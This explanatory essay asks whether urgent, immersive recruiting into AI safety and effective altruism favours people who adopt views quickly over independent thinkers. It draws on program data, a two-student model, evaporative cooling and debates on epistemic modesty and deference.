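# Whether intense recruiting selects for deference over independent judgment in AI safety

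## What the worry is and how people enter AI safety

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy aimed at keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some people in and around the field worry that urgent outreach, run by people who measure success by the number of converts, may attract those who adopt a community's views quickly and put off those who would question them.

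Much of the field's early money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do the most good. Others came from the rationalist community, a group centered on the forum LessWrong that focuses on clear reasoning and took up AI risk early. Nearly all the direct evidence about recruiting comes from these two communities. They overlap with AI safety but are distinct from it, so we may learn little from an EA student group about a researcher whom an AI company hired from a physics department.

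Journalists have voiced a related worry. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (around the end of 2025) describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings, in a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". In it, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares academics' old distrust of AI safety to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

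### Impressions, beliefs and deference

Suppose a student, Ines, joins a reading group and someone asks her when AI will match humans at most kinds of work. She would say 2040, based on what she knows of how the systems have improved and where they still fail. Her discussion leader and two researchers she admires say 2029.

Ines's independent impression is 2040, which is what she would believe from examining the reasons herself, before adjusting for what others think. Under Aird's definition in *Independent impressions* (2021), other people's reasons can shape this impression, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. If one of the researchers shows Ines a graph of AI progress, and she works through it and changes her estimate to 2035, her independent impression becomes 2035. If she changes her estimate because the researcher seems clever, her independent impression is still 2040.

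Her all-things-considered belief, which also gives weight to other people's views, might be 2031. Aird thinks people probably should adjust in this way, so a gap between the two numbers doesn't indicate a problem.

Deference is holding or acting on a belief because someone else holds it, without having checked the reasons. It comes in degrees. Ines defers somewhat when she lowers her estimate from 2035 to 2031, and completely when she says 2029 because her discussion leader did. She also defers if she acts on the leader's estimate by leaving university while her own reasoning still leads her to 2040.

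An inside view is a person's own working model of a question, detailed enough that they can reach answers without asking an authority. Ines would have one on AI timelines if she could estimate how fast computing power and algorithms are improving, derive a date from that, and work out how far the date would slip if the supply of chips halved. Anyone can form an independent impression in five minutes, but an inside view like this probably takes months, and most people who work on AI safety will lack one on most of the questions that matter to them.

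The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Independent impression* traces the distinction to a blog comment in which Rolf Nelson regretted that there was no accepted term for the opinion each person held before factoring in everyone else's. Gregory Lewis later made the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". In philosophy, *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a similar case, in which a person accepts that the experts are probably right although her original view still seems right to her. It argues that such leftover inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate.

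A recruiter who hears "2029" from two students cannot tell which one built a model and which one copied the answer. It is also uncomfortable to be the student who says 2040. Replying to a newcomer's post, *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA*, one commenter concedes that on alignment "it's hard to do independent thinking without feeling like a fool", but urges people to risk it anyway. Another commenter points out that each person has to decide which questions to study deeply and which to mainly defer on.

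### What makes recruiting intense

Intense recruiting is outreach that combines urgency, a short time to decide, social immersion (retreats, many one-to-one talks) and staff who are judged by how many people they convert. A public lecture on AI risk can be urgent, but the audience goes home to their own friends and doesn't owe anyone an answer. An ordinary job advert has a deadline, but an applicant who changes her mind loses only the job, and the employer rarely cares what she believes about the future. At a retreat, a student faces all these pressures at once. She hears that time is short from people she has just come to like, who hope for an answer before she leaves and whose own success depends on her decision.

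One measure of an EA student group is the number of "highly engaged EAs" (HEAs) it produces. An HEA is a convert whose plans are strongly shaped by EA.

The clearest current example from within AI safety itself is Kairos (2026), an organisation that supports university groups and runs training programmes. It has raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving. Its staff reviewed past participants and found around 80 who had since taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations. They also try to estimate how many of these "career conversions" would have happened anyway. Kairos once assumed that its strongest participants would take one to three years to have an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, mostly because people feel more urgency, and it reports participants dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs. Kairos considers short in-person workshops the best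 way it knows to get people already familiar with the ideas to switch to full-time work in the field.

So urgency, speed, immersion and counting are all present, but they don't fully match the definition. Kairos counts jobs taken rather than opinions adopted, and it uses the count to assess programmes, not individual staff. Someone who decides at a weekend workshop may also have been considering the question for a year.

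MATS, the field's best-known research fellowship, once replied to critics of mass movement-building that if advanced AI is a long way off, slower and more careful research seems prudent, and growing the field rapidly is a risk. On that reasoning, the case for deciding quickly depends on how soon advanced AI will arrive. Somebody put that question to Ines, and she is in a poor position to check the answer.

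### The routes in, and the competition for places

Many people start with a course. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs free online courses in which about eight people read set texts and discuss them with a facilitator. Each course takes 25 to 40 hours, spread over five days or five weeks. By November 2026 BlueDot had more than 10,000 alumni, and it reported that a quarter of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. It also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs to work in AI safety.

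Students more often meet the subject through a campus group and its introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course lasting several weeks. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide from about 2024, pools the experience of organisers from 13 groups. They guessed that seven weeks was about the right length, and they favoured socials every week or two, with retreats and other events reserved for members. They voted nine to two for accepting fewer than half of applicants, and nine to three against selecting for talent over motivation. They also advised holding the reading inside the sessions, because many participants did not read properly at home. This has some bearing on the worry, since participants who skip the reading but accept its conclusion are deferring to others.

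University AI safety groups matter more than their size suggests. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which began looking in July 2026 for students willing to start new groups, cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks in which university groups were the most common career influence. The initiative counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. Its organisers say it is not uncommon for strong students to go from "vaguely interested student" to full-time hire in six to twelve months.

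In-person workshops, the most immersive format, reach far fewer people. Kairos planned six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each, or about 180 places in total.

Mentored research programmes come next and turn away most applicants. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 126 (5.7%) received offers. According to Transformer, applications to the fellowship had grown roughly twentyfold in three years. SPAR, a larger training programme that Kairos runs, received 6,000 applications in its latest 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites estimated acceptance rates of 3 to 10% for the selective full-time programmes and about 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program. One unsuccessful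 applicant, yeedrag (2025), recorded in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* spending 22 hours on a single MATS application, including a coding test and a trial task.

Selective programmes are immersive too. MATS fellows share an office, meals and housing, with parties, hikes or film nights every week, and they usually work on problems that other people have chosen. Anthropic's four-month programme has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows went on to join the company. Its mentors pitch projects, which fellows then choose from and shape. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected projects from four programmes in December 2026 and treats each as evidence of a senior researcher's research agenda, meaning a connected programme of work based on a view of what the problem is and what would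 help. Apprentices in any science learn by working on a supervisor's project. This involves deferring about what to do next, but it is weak evidence of whether the apprentice shares the supervisor's beliefs.

Policy people have their own version, such as the supervised research projects that GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents. Senior people can now skip the student routes. Anthropic (2026) advertised paid placements of six weeks to six months for professors, founders and staff-level engineers, reasoning that they already know how to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing. This is ordinary hiring, and the concerns about retreats do not obviously apply to it.

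The number of people working in AI safety is hard to pin down. BlueDot Impact refers to "only a few thousand people" working to make AI go well. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used staffing at the AI companies to estimate roughly that those focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. The two figures cover different groups. Even by the larger figure, a single round of SPAR may receive more applications than there are people in the field it trains people for.

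### Four claims inside one worry

People usually voice the worry as a single thought. It contains four claims, and each could be true without the next:

1. Intense recruiting favours people who agree fast.
2. People who agree fast are more deferential than others.
3. They stay deferential after entering, or the field rewards them for it.
4. The field's research suffers.

The claim about fast agreement concerns a selection effect, in which a group differs from the population it came from because of who entered or stayed, not because anyone changed their mind. A simple model with two students, Alice and Bob, shows how this could happen, and a former organiser at Columbia University believes he saw it happen. Programme data can test part of the claim. MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order.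 MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) reports that mentors later shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% in the bottom fifth. A randomly chosen shortlisted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who wasn't shortlisted about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had listed made almost no difference.

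Applicants who agreed with the reference order, then, were more likely to get in, but it is less clear why. The formula that decided which empirical researchers reached the mentors weighed research, technical and soft skills but not the risk ranking, so perhaps better-prepared applicants simply did well on both. The score also doesn't show how quickly an applicant reached the reference order, which could have taken an afternoon or three years of argument.

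Because of that gap, fast agreement and deference need separate evidence. Someone may agree within an hour because she has worried about the same thing since school, or because the argument is good and she followed it. Someone else may take months to agree because he is waiting for a more prestigious person to agree first. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what each believed based on the reasons alone, before and after the pitch, which an attendance list doesn't record.

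Even if people who agree quickly defer more when they join, they may grow out of it. Ines, for example, could copy the 2029 date in October and have her own model two years later. Rewards inside the field could also make people who arrived independent more deferential. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* (2026) reports that a reference from an AI safety organisation was the strongest kind an applicant could have. That may be because these referees recognise good research, but applicants who need their references also have a reason not to annoy them.

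Even if recruiting selects for deference, it doesn't follow that research suffers. A person can take the danger of AI on trust and still run a careful experiment on whether a model deceives its users. Deference would do more damage in the choice of threat model, the step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, because a mistake there misdirects every project that builds on it. Research could also narrow without any influence from recruiters. Transformer reports that a small group of donors is behind many of the training programmes, and even independent-minded researchers would drift towards the work those donors fund.

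## How recruiting for quick agreement could filter people

### Alice, Bob and the organiser

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (Hawking, 2022) gives the fullest account of how recruiting could favour fast agreement. Theo Hawking arrived at university already familiar with EA, stayed away from the student group because it seemed to be trying too hard, and later collected similar stories from friends. Hawking's argument is about EA student groups, although at least one organiser Hawking met wanted to turn undergraduates into AI safety researchers. The argument relies on an example of two imaginary students at the first session of an introductory fellowship.

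Alice has talked to communists, crypto enthusiasts and people on the alt-right. She has learned that anyone with a new view of what matters will have arguments an undergraduate can't answer on the spot, so losing an argument doesn't move her much. The organisers might be right, and it would be important if they were, so she suspends judgement and disputes some of their assumptions. She is unimpressed when the facilitators thank her for her concerns but keep building on the same assumptions.

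Bob came to university without much idea of what to do with his life, and he would like someone to tell him. The session offers him important work and a group of friends who share his goals. He isn't sure the arguments are right and wouldn't know how to check them. But he wants them to be right, and if they are, he should start helping soon.

An organiser may believe her employer hired her to produce ten more highly engaged EAs (HEAs), and sincerely think those ten will help with the world's biggest problems. If she spends an hour with Bob, he might become another organiser, whereas an hour with Alice will be spent discussing the foundations of the duty to rescue strangers, and Alice may still say no at the end. Hawking accepts that choosing Bob could be right in any single case, but the harm comes when many organisers make the same choice for years.

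Hawking calls the model speculative and expects each group to filter only slightly. But on a list of skills that EA's leaders said they lacked, the ability to work out what matters most ranked above technical expertise in AI. Hawking expects people with that ability to point out flaws in a pitch when they first hear it, so even a slight filter against them is worrying.

### What a head count leaves out

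Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Exam results give a school some idea of what its pupils know, until teachers start drilling them on past papers. According to Hawking, the people who first wanted EA to grow pictured a larger movement whose members also reasoned well and worked well together. When the plan was passed down to a student one year into a degree, it included only the enthusiasm and a number to aim for.

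HEAs are easy to identify and count. It is much harder to spot a civil servant who has thought seriously about the ideas and would take a call from someone who works on them, or a student who will come to agree in two years. People who leave are harder still to notice, because someone who walks out of an introductory talk seldom explains why, and the friends she warns off never come. A group could therefore lose a dozen people like Alice in the same year that it counts its most HEAs.

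This worry predates the HEA count. *Movement Collapse Scenarios* (rebecca_baron, 2019) describes a scenario in which EA ends up "unintentionally Goodharting" itself by pursuing its own community and lifestyle instead of the good it set out to do. Some members would notice and take their talents elsewhere, which would make the problem worse.

Hawking makes a partial exception for AI safety, where one person who works on the problem may be worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who find it fairly important but wouldn't change careers for it. Counting committed people therefore makes some sense. But Hawking also thinks that a few researchers, who reason unusually well, account for most of the field's value. If so, a group that gives up good reasoning to recruit more people risks losing its best members to gain average ones. This argument depends heavily on the claim about the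 best researchers, which Hawking asserts without evidence.

### A campus of 1,000 students

Suppose 1,000 students hear a pitch, of whom 300 check arguments slowly and 700 quickly adopt the views of the people around them. By the end of one weekend, 10% of the checkers and 40% of the adopters agree with the organisers. The filter would reverse after three months if 60% of the checkers then agreed and the adopters stayed at 40%. It would also reverse if the weekend took place on a campus where most students ridicule the view and only 3% of the adopters accepted it.

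| Situation | Checkers who agree | Adopters who agree | Checkers among recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one weekend | 30 | 280 | 30 of 310 (10%) |
| After three months | 180 | 280 | 180 of 460 (39%) |
| After one weekend, where students ridicule the view | 30 | 21 | 30 of 51 (59%) |

Checkers make up 30% of the campus, so the weekend leaves them heavily under-represented and the three months leave them somewhat over-represented. In general, if a fraction *c* of checkers and a fraction *d* of adopters agree, the ratio of checkers to adopters among the recruits is

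(300 × *c*) / (700 × *d*) = 3/7 × *c*/*d*.

Recruiting's effect on the share of checkers depends only on *c*/*d*. Whenever *c* exceeds *d*, checkers make up a larger share of recruits than of the campus, regardless of how many people join.

The organiser who counts on Sunday evening hasn't turned anyone away. There are 150 checkers who would have agreed by the third month, and if she stays in touch with them they arrive late and the filter disappears. They are lost only if she stops talking to them or if the weekend puts them off for good. That is why it matters that Alice's facilitators thanked her and moved on. A slow thinker can survive a quick count, but she may not come back to people who ignored her question. (Keeping the conversation going for three months also costs more than a weekend does.)

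The 39% figure also depends on the case for the view holding up when checked. If the case is weak and only 12% of the checkers ever accept the view, they would make up 36 of 316 recruits, or 11%, after three months. Waiting would have gained the organiser almost nothing, though the low acceptance rate would be evidence that her argument is weak.

On the campus that ridicules the view, adopters still take on the opinion around them, which is hostile. So a filter for quick agreement can favour adopters or screen them out, depending on the opinion around them, and joining an unpopular cause can be a sign of independence. A two-day retreat complicates this, because it takes adopters away from campus and surrounds them with people who hold the organisers' opinion. While there, they might agree at something like the 40% rate even if people on their campus ridicule the view, though some of them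 would presumably drop it after returning.

The same arithmetic applies over time. If a cause starts out as a joke and becomes respectable, the share of checkers among its new recruits could fall from 59% to 10% even if the outreach stays the same. Older members who remember sharper newcomers may be blaming recruiters for a change caused by the cause's new respectability.

Dividing students into two types is a simplification, because the same student may defer on some questions and not on others. She may spend months checking a claim about AI but adopt her friends' opinion on animal welfare after one conversation.

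### When recruits become recruiters

Hawking imagines a method that produces ten HEAs in a year, two of whom then organise in the same way. If each organiser serves for one year, the method brings in 10 people, then 20, 40 and 80, which makes 150 in four years. A slower group that recruits ten a year and trains one successor brings in 40. If the fast group's recruits include the weekend share of checkers and the slow group's include the three-month share, checkers make up about 16% of the 190 recruits, because the slow group supplies only 40 of them.

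Copying by itself can't take the share below the fast group's 10%. The share would fall further only if the method kept getting worse. Hawking gives a reason to expect this, which is that organisers train successors who found the pitch compelling, and the strategies that spread most are those a newcomer can pick up quickly. Fast growth also leaves a group short of people who could answer Alice, because if membership doubles every year, half the members have been there less than a year.

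### Who leaves after joining

Filtering can continue after people join, since members choose whether to stay. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and was one of the first people to write about AI risk, proposed that groups lose their doubters in the same way that a trapped cloud of atoms loses its fastest atoms. Only the fastest can cross the energy barrier around the cloud, and each one that escapes takes more than its share of energy, which leaves the rest of the cloud colder.

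A group might have five members who are 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% sure of its central belief, an average of 77%. If the member at 50% leaves after a scandal, the average rises to 84%, although nobody has become surer. The member at 70% is then the group's sceptic, and its debates range only from her view to that of the member at 95%.

The people who remain may then change their minds too. Sunstein (2019) reports in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* that members who deliberate together typically become more extreme in the direction they already leaned, and that this effect is stronger when people who dislike that direction leave. Yudkowsky saw something like it on a transhumanist mailing list, where a small group of social democrats insulted every libertarian. Most of the libertarians left or stopped posting, and the list moved well to the left. A commenter on *Evaporative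 cooling of group beliefs current example* credits Russell Hardin with proposing the idea before the analogy was made, in a book that explained apparently irrational behaviour as rational choice.

Later evidence has weakened the best-known case behind this idea. Yudkowsky wanted to explain why cults often seem to come back stronger after a prophecy fails, and took an example from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger and two other psychologists about a group that expected flying saucers to rescue its members from a flood. One member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land. According to the book, the rest became more committed and began to recruit. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used newly unsealed archives to show that the members had been recruiting well before the predicted date, that their leader recanted, and that the group soon dissolved. Kelly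 adds that studies of other groups generally failed to find the surge in recruiting, and that scholars may have overestimated how often cults survive because surviving cults are easier to find.

Baggio and Amouroux (2026), in *When Criticism Fails*, reject Kelly's charge that Festinger and his colleagues deliberately deceived their readers, but don't dispute that the book may have distorted what happened. Doubters may still leave first, but in this case the people who stayed did not become a stronger group, and losing its doubters may cause a group to collapse.

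Carvalho and Sacks (2023), in *Radicalisation*, model an organisation whose leaders deliberately make it more extreme by screening out moderates and recruiting only radicals. Its membership falls at first, then grows larger and more extreme. Their subject is radical movements, and Hawking's organiser, who has ten HEAs to find, would try to avoid the early loss of members.

Yudkowsky advised groups to be slow to expel dissenters, because once the oddest member is gone, someone else becomes the odd one out. A member who disagrees with everything is useful because milder critics look reasonable beside him. But Yudkowsky also saw some truth in Thomas Kuhn's view that a science makes real progress only after its members stop explaining themselves to outsiders and take a large body of technical knowledge for granted. A research group would get little done if it reopened its founding assumptions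 for every new recruit who questioned them.

### Choosing people for value-alignment

An employer can avoid those arguments by hiring people who already accept the assumptions. People in EA usually call this value-alignment, a term unrelated to aligning AI systems. Carla Zoe Cremer argued, from her experience of the movement between 2015 and 2020, that value-alignment would do harm in the long run.

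Cremer couldn't find a concise public definition of the term. EA organisations seemed to use it for people who supported EA, shared its general worldview, or worked on the problems it considered most important. In practice, she thought, people counted as aligned once they had adopted enough of the community's norms, from its ethics and methods to its diet and favourite blogs. She granted that such people work together smoothly, since colleagues get little done while they are still debating basics such as whether to trust the scientific method.

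Her objection was that EA doesn't yet know what doing the most good consists of, so it depends on noticing its own mistakes. An outside criticism gets a proper investigation only if someone inside, preferably someone with influence, finds it plausible enough to ask for one. The more alike the members are, the less likely they are to include such a person. Small disagreements are welcome and reassure everyone that the group is open to criticism, but a member who questions something central risks looking like someone who doesn't get it. Leaders award grants and jobs to people who think as they do, and those who feel out of place leave or never apply.

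This filter differs from the one in Hawking's model because it selects for people's conclusions, regardless of how quickly they reach them. Alice could pass after two years of hard thought if she reached the expected conclusions, and Bob could pass by copying those conclusions in a weekend.

Cremer said she believed this mechanism existed but didn't know how strong it was. One reader replied that people become more sceptical the closer they are to the work, and that the deference she described is more common among people on the edge of the movement. If that is right, the people employers hire may be more independent than she feared. Another reader thought the stakes depended on EA's role, because a movement that would settle humanity's whole future would need far more diversity than one that only lobbies for future generations.

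### Other reasons recruits might agree

If almost everyone in a student group ranks the world's problems in the same order, recruiters may have favoured deferential people, but the group could also have reached agreement in other ways.

The members may have shared the outlook before anyone approached them. In a 2019 survey that Cremer cites, 81% of EAs leaned towards consequentialism, compared with 23% of professional philosophers. Consequentialism is the view that the results of an act determine whether it is right, and a consequentialist new to EA needs little persuading. rebecca_baron also observed that EA tends to attract people with similar backgrounds and styles of thinking. Such a group is narrow, but its members needn't be deferential. A shared outlook doesn't determine who joins, either. Hawking had read much of the movement's favourite material before university and still avoided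 the student group.

People may also agree because the evidence is good and looking at it carefully leads them to the same conclusion. One commenter on *Smuggled assumptions in "declining epistemic quality"* points out that good reasoning often converges. Another appeals to Aumann's agreement theorem, which says roughly that two people must have equal estimates if they start from the same prior probabilities, update them correctly, and each knows the other's current estimate (and knows that the other knows, and so on). A third replies that people never start from the same priors on important questions, and gives AI risk as an example. The theorem therefore can't show that a group's agreement on AI risk is rational, though it does show that agreement alone doesn't prove deference.

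People who defend a surprising view often add that most of those who have studied the arguments in depth accept them. In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, Noosphere89 (2025) relays a reason for caution from the economist Philip Trammell. Suppose 1,000 people hear the case for a claim in rounds, and at each round half of the listeners find the case too weak and leave. About 60 people reach the fifth round, all of whom accepted the first four. If all 1,000 had stayed to the end, most would have remained unconvinced. The believers will also have heard, in the next round, an answer to the objection that made any particular sceptic leave, so each sceptic looks mistaken to nearly everyone who went further.

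Nobody in that process defers, because each listener judges each round for herself, but the group left at the end is still far more convinced than the group that started. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects* describes this kind of selection as an important factor in EA thinking about AI safety and other existential risks, and as especially dangerous there because so many of the arguments are qualitative.

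Comparing the arguments on both sides gives better evidence than counting believers, which partly answers this concern. Raemon, a LessWrong user, was slow to accept the case for AI risk because he could imagine clever people talking him into something false. He came around over four years, partly because he read the critics and concluded that they had missed the main points. Noosphere89 accepts that bad criticism is some evidence but thinks that, with selection this strong, anyone can learn only a limited amount from arguments.

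Another participant in that discussion, 1a3orn, compares such groups to email fraud, in which an incredible opening drives away sceptics early. The comparison draws on Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*. A fraudster spends time on everyone who replies, so he loses money on people who later see through him, and an absurd first message discourages those people from replying. An organiser with a few hours for one-to-one talks has a similar problem, and a strange or demanding pitch could spare her some arguments even if she doesn't intend it to. But the idea lacks support even for fraud. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps most of the absurd ones come from beginners and rarely work.

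Finally, people may have changed after they joined. Another commenter on *Smuggled assumptions in “declining epistemic quality”* suggests imagining that equally intelligent and thoughtful people are randomly assigned to either a physics community or a multi-level marketing scheme. A few years later, the two groups would reason very differently, and selection couldn't explain the difference because the assignment was random. If EA or AI safety groups change people in this way, admitting more students like Alice would help only until the group's norms changed them too.

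To separate these explanations, researchers would have to track students' beliefs from the start for about a year, including those of students who leave. If views already match at the start, members arrived with a shared outlook, but if they match only after a year, the agreement developed within the group. The effect of good evidence is the hardest to isolate because it could persuade people at any stage.

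### Replies to Hawking

Some organisers thought Hawking had seen a real pattern but misread its cause. James, of the Global Challenges Project, an organisation that worked with EA student groups, agreed that organisers concentrate on people who show the most interest and agreement at the start. But in his experience, most organisers were studying for a degree and had only a few hours a week for the group. He said they talked to people who agreed because it was easier, and lacked the time or patience for those who didn't. He wrote that the HEA measure was rather vague, and that small, chaotic student groups weren't very good at optimising for anything. He added that pressure from funders to produce HEAs would be "super bad", and asked to hear from anyone who had experienced it.

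Alice leaves under either explanation, but the remedy differs. James concluded that student groups needed more resources so that organisers could spend time with people like her. If Hawking is right about targets, more money might bring more professional staff who know how to hit them. Since 2022, conditions have also changed. Kairos, which is well funded and tracks career changes, is far better equipped to pursue a target than the groups James described. It can also more easily fund long conversations with doubters, so professionalisation doesn't make James's reply wrong, but tired volunteers can no longer be the whole explanation.

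A commenter on Hawking's post made a simpler objection, that anyone can invent students. In a story about Cindy and Dennis, the independent sceptic finds EA attractive because its members like to argue, while the aimless believer goes to another table at the freshers' fair. Hawking's model allows this outcome, which in the invented campus above would mean setting *c* higher than *d* from the first weekend.

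*Be less trusting of intuitive arguments about social phenomena* (2022) extends this objection to a whole style of reasoning. Its author, an economist by training, says EAs accept both evaporative cooling and the claim that EA selects for uncritical people because these ideas sound right and fit a few anecdotes. Economists have tested many arguments of that kind with large datasets, and the post lists several that it considers refuted. One, which closely resembles the story of Alice and Bob, holds that people with weak family ties and poor job prospects are the most likely to emigrate and are also more likely to commit crimes, so immigration must raise crime in rich countries. Each step sounds reasonable, but the post treats the conclusion as false. It also cites the minimum wage, probably the most heavily studied question in social science, as a case where intuition misled most economists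 for decades. Some readers thought the examples unfair because few people find all of them intuitive to begin with.

One critic of student groups told sceptics that she based her view on time spent with organisers and new recruits, and on friends who agreed with EA's ideas but kept their distance because the local group seemed to want "EA bots", rather than on a neat theory. She in turn questioned the reasoning of organisers who had told her that it was fine to avoid disagreeing with newcomers at first, because people who became excited about doing good would learn to think carefully later. As far as she could see, this rested only on the organisers' intuition. She added that if most attempts to change people have little effect, as the sceptics said, retreats and fellowships may have little effect too.

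An organiser with two years' experience answered that the students he met through his group were curious and very good at critical thinking. He didn't mention animal welfare in first conversations because it reliably put people off, and he wanted systematic evidence of harm before giving up the extra attendance. A regression showing that recruits from groups like his were less critical of ideas than comparable students would persuade him. He and the critic didn't settle who the comparable students would be. The critic thought the average undergraduate was too low a standard and suggested comparing recruits with members of the university's libertarian society.

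## When newcomers should defer, and what a field loses if most do

### The case for averaging

Ines lowered her estimate from 2035 to 2031 because three people she admired said 2029. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) offers an argument that she was right to do this, and that more confident people should do the same. Lewis thinks people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other person who is equally good at judging the question.

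Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees, and each has told the other everything they noticed about a particular tree. Adam is still 80% sure it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. A stranger who knew only this would do best to say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them, and Adam has no better reason to favour himself. Adam may find the leaves more convincing than Beatrice does, but his 80% already takes them into account. If he moves to 60% and then goes back up a little because of the leaves, he counts them twice.

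Larger groups do better. If people's errors are independent, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the typical error of one guess, and the average of 100 has a tenth. Where real experts exist, Lewis thinks non-experts should give their own opinions almost no weight, just as nobody with an atomic clock would adjust it by a sundial. If Ines treats the three others as her equals, the average of her 2035 and their three 2029s falls midway through 2030, close to the figure she chose. If she treats them as experts, she should move nearly all the way to 2029.

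People who reject expert opinion often say that the experts are biased. Lewis asks how the critic is any better, since an amateur economist probably shares the professionals' ideological blind spots and knows less economics. He compares people with a reputation for being right when the consensus was wrong to venture capitalists, whose bets pay off more often than chance would predict but still usually fail.

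Averaging people's estimates can fail when they have different evidence. Lewis borrows an example from Hal Finney, in which two coins land out of sight. One person learns that the first coin is heads, another learns that the second is heads, and both report a 50% chance that both coins are heads. The average is 50%, but each can work out that the other would have said 0% after seeing tails, so the right answer is 100%. A newcomer will therefore often learn more by asking a researcher what evidence they have than by asking for a probability.

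Lewis's argument also leaves open whom to defer to. He thought EA and the rationalist community had got this badly wrong, dismissing outside experts too easily while showing "fawning obeisance" to a few leaders of their own. A commenter on Luise (2023), *In defence of epistemic modesty [distillation]* called these two habits low communal modesty and high individual modesty. The commenter thought that EA members mostly follow the community's estimate of the danger from AI, and that it is debatable whether the community should listen more to mainstream AI researchers. So a recruit who adopts her group's views over a weekend is following Lewis's advice only if she has some reason to think the group contains the relevant experts.

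### Acting on an unfinished argument

Nobody has time to find such reasons for every question. The essay *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests picking one question each month or year to start becoming an expert on, and deferring on the rest for now. At that pace, a student who refused to act until she had checked the whole case for working on AI safety might not start for years.

In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris describes an argument he accepted as soon as he heard it: superintelligence would matter enormously and nobody knew what goal to give it, so it might be useful to find out. He later saw that this skipped several steps. AI might improve gradually, some other technology might transform the world first, or useful work might have to wait until people knew how advanced AI would be built. He came to think that each objection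 had a good answer, and after ten years he didn't regret agreeing so fast, though he did regret mistaking a sketch of an argument for a complete one.

His remedy comes from Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Someone who hasn't yet proved a step can write "sorry", and Lean will accept the step provisionally and check the rest. Shlegeris suggests that people lay out their reasons for what they do in the same way and mark every step they have taken on trust. Ines might write that advanced AI could come within 15 years, that it could escape human control, that research done now could prevent this, and that the institute offering her a job does such research. If she has checked only the first step, she would put "sorry" beside the other three. She can still take the job, but if she later hears that the institute's main line of research has failed, she'll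 know which step to reconsider.

Suppose a newcomer organises workshops for an AI safety institute. How much her workshops help depends on whether the institute is right about AI, not on whether she worked out its threat model herself or privately doubts it. Shlegeris wants people in operations to be able to work without feeling insecure that full-time researchers have better models of the world. He fears a culture that treats people as fools for trusting others' judgement, but also one in which nobody dares to say that an argument makes no sense to them.

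*Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests ways to be honest about deferring. A person who can't defend a claim can name someone she trusts on it and say that anyone who wants to change her mind should debate that person. She can also say what would end her trust, such as a run of visible mistakes. The essay ranks deferring openly below doing original work but well above deferring while pretending not to. Its author has mentored many newcomers to AI safety, at MATS among other places, and describes workshops where newcomers asked established people what was important. The author never found a way to make these newcomers see that they were "downloading a consensus".

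### The complaint about EA

In *Deference Culture in EA* (2022), Joey Savoie objects to deference among people who have outgrown it. He describes John, who has read one book about EA, has a settled career and gives a tenth of his income to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities full-time. Savoie thinks John is doing exactly the right thing. His other example, Sally, has led a student group, works for an EA organisation and knows of funding opportunities that most people have missed. She spends several dozen hours investigating them, decides that professional grantmakers must know better, and splits her donation evenly between EA's main funds. Savoie considers this a real loss, because Sally could have been one of those grantmakers had she taken a different job.

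He therefore thinks people should investigate more as they gain experience, especially on questions that depend on values. A doctor can read a scan better than her patient can, but GiveWell's staff have no comparable authority on how much extra income is worth as much as saving a life.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, doubted that EA was unusually deferential. The graduate students and law students he had known also deferred, but they just said "I think X". EA members expect one another to give evidence, so they say so when their evidence is someone else's opinion. If Kokotajlo is right, counting how often people admit to deferring would make the most candid group look the most deferential.

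A commenter called Judith answered that EA members still defer a lot by the standards they claim to hold. Kokotajlo agreed, adding that more of them should defer less and that their deference on AI timelines in particular had frustrated him. Another commenter pointed out that openness doesn't reduce deference, and that there may be no experts worth deferring to on moral philosophy and the distant future. Stefan Schubert disagreed, saying that people in general overrate their own beliefs and that EA members probably do too, though less than most. When another commenter asked him for examples, he said he couldn't demonstrate any, because whether someone deferred too little depends on whether one thinks the consensus was right.

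Savoie's argument for ignoring experienced people ran into the same difficulty. He cited two projects that they had advised against, his own charity incubator and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed five months later, and a jury convicted its founder of fraud.

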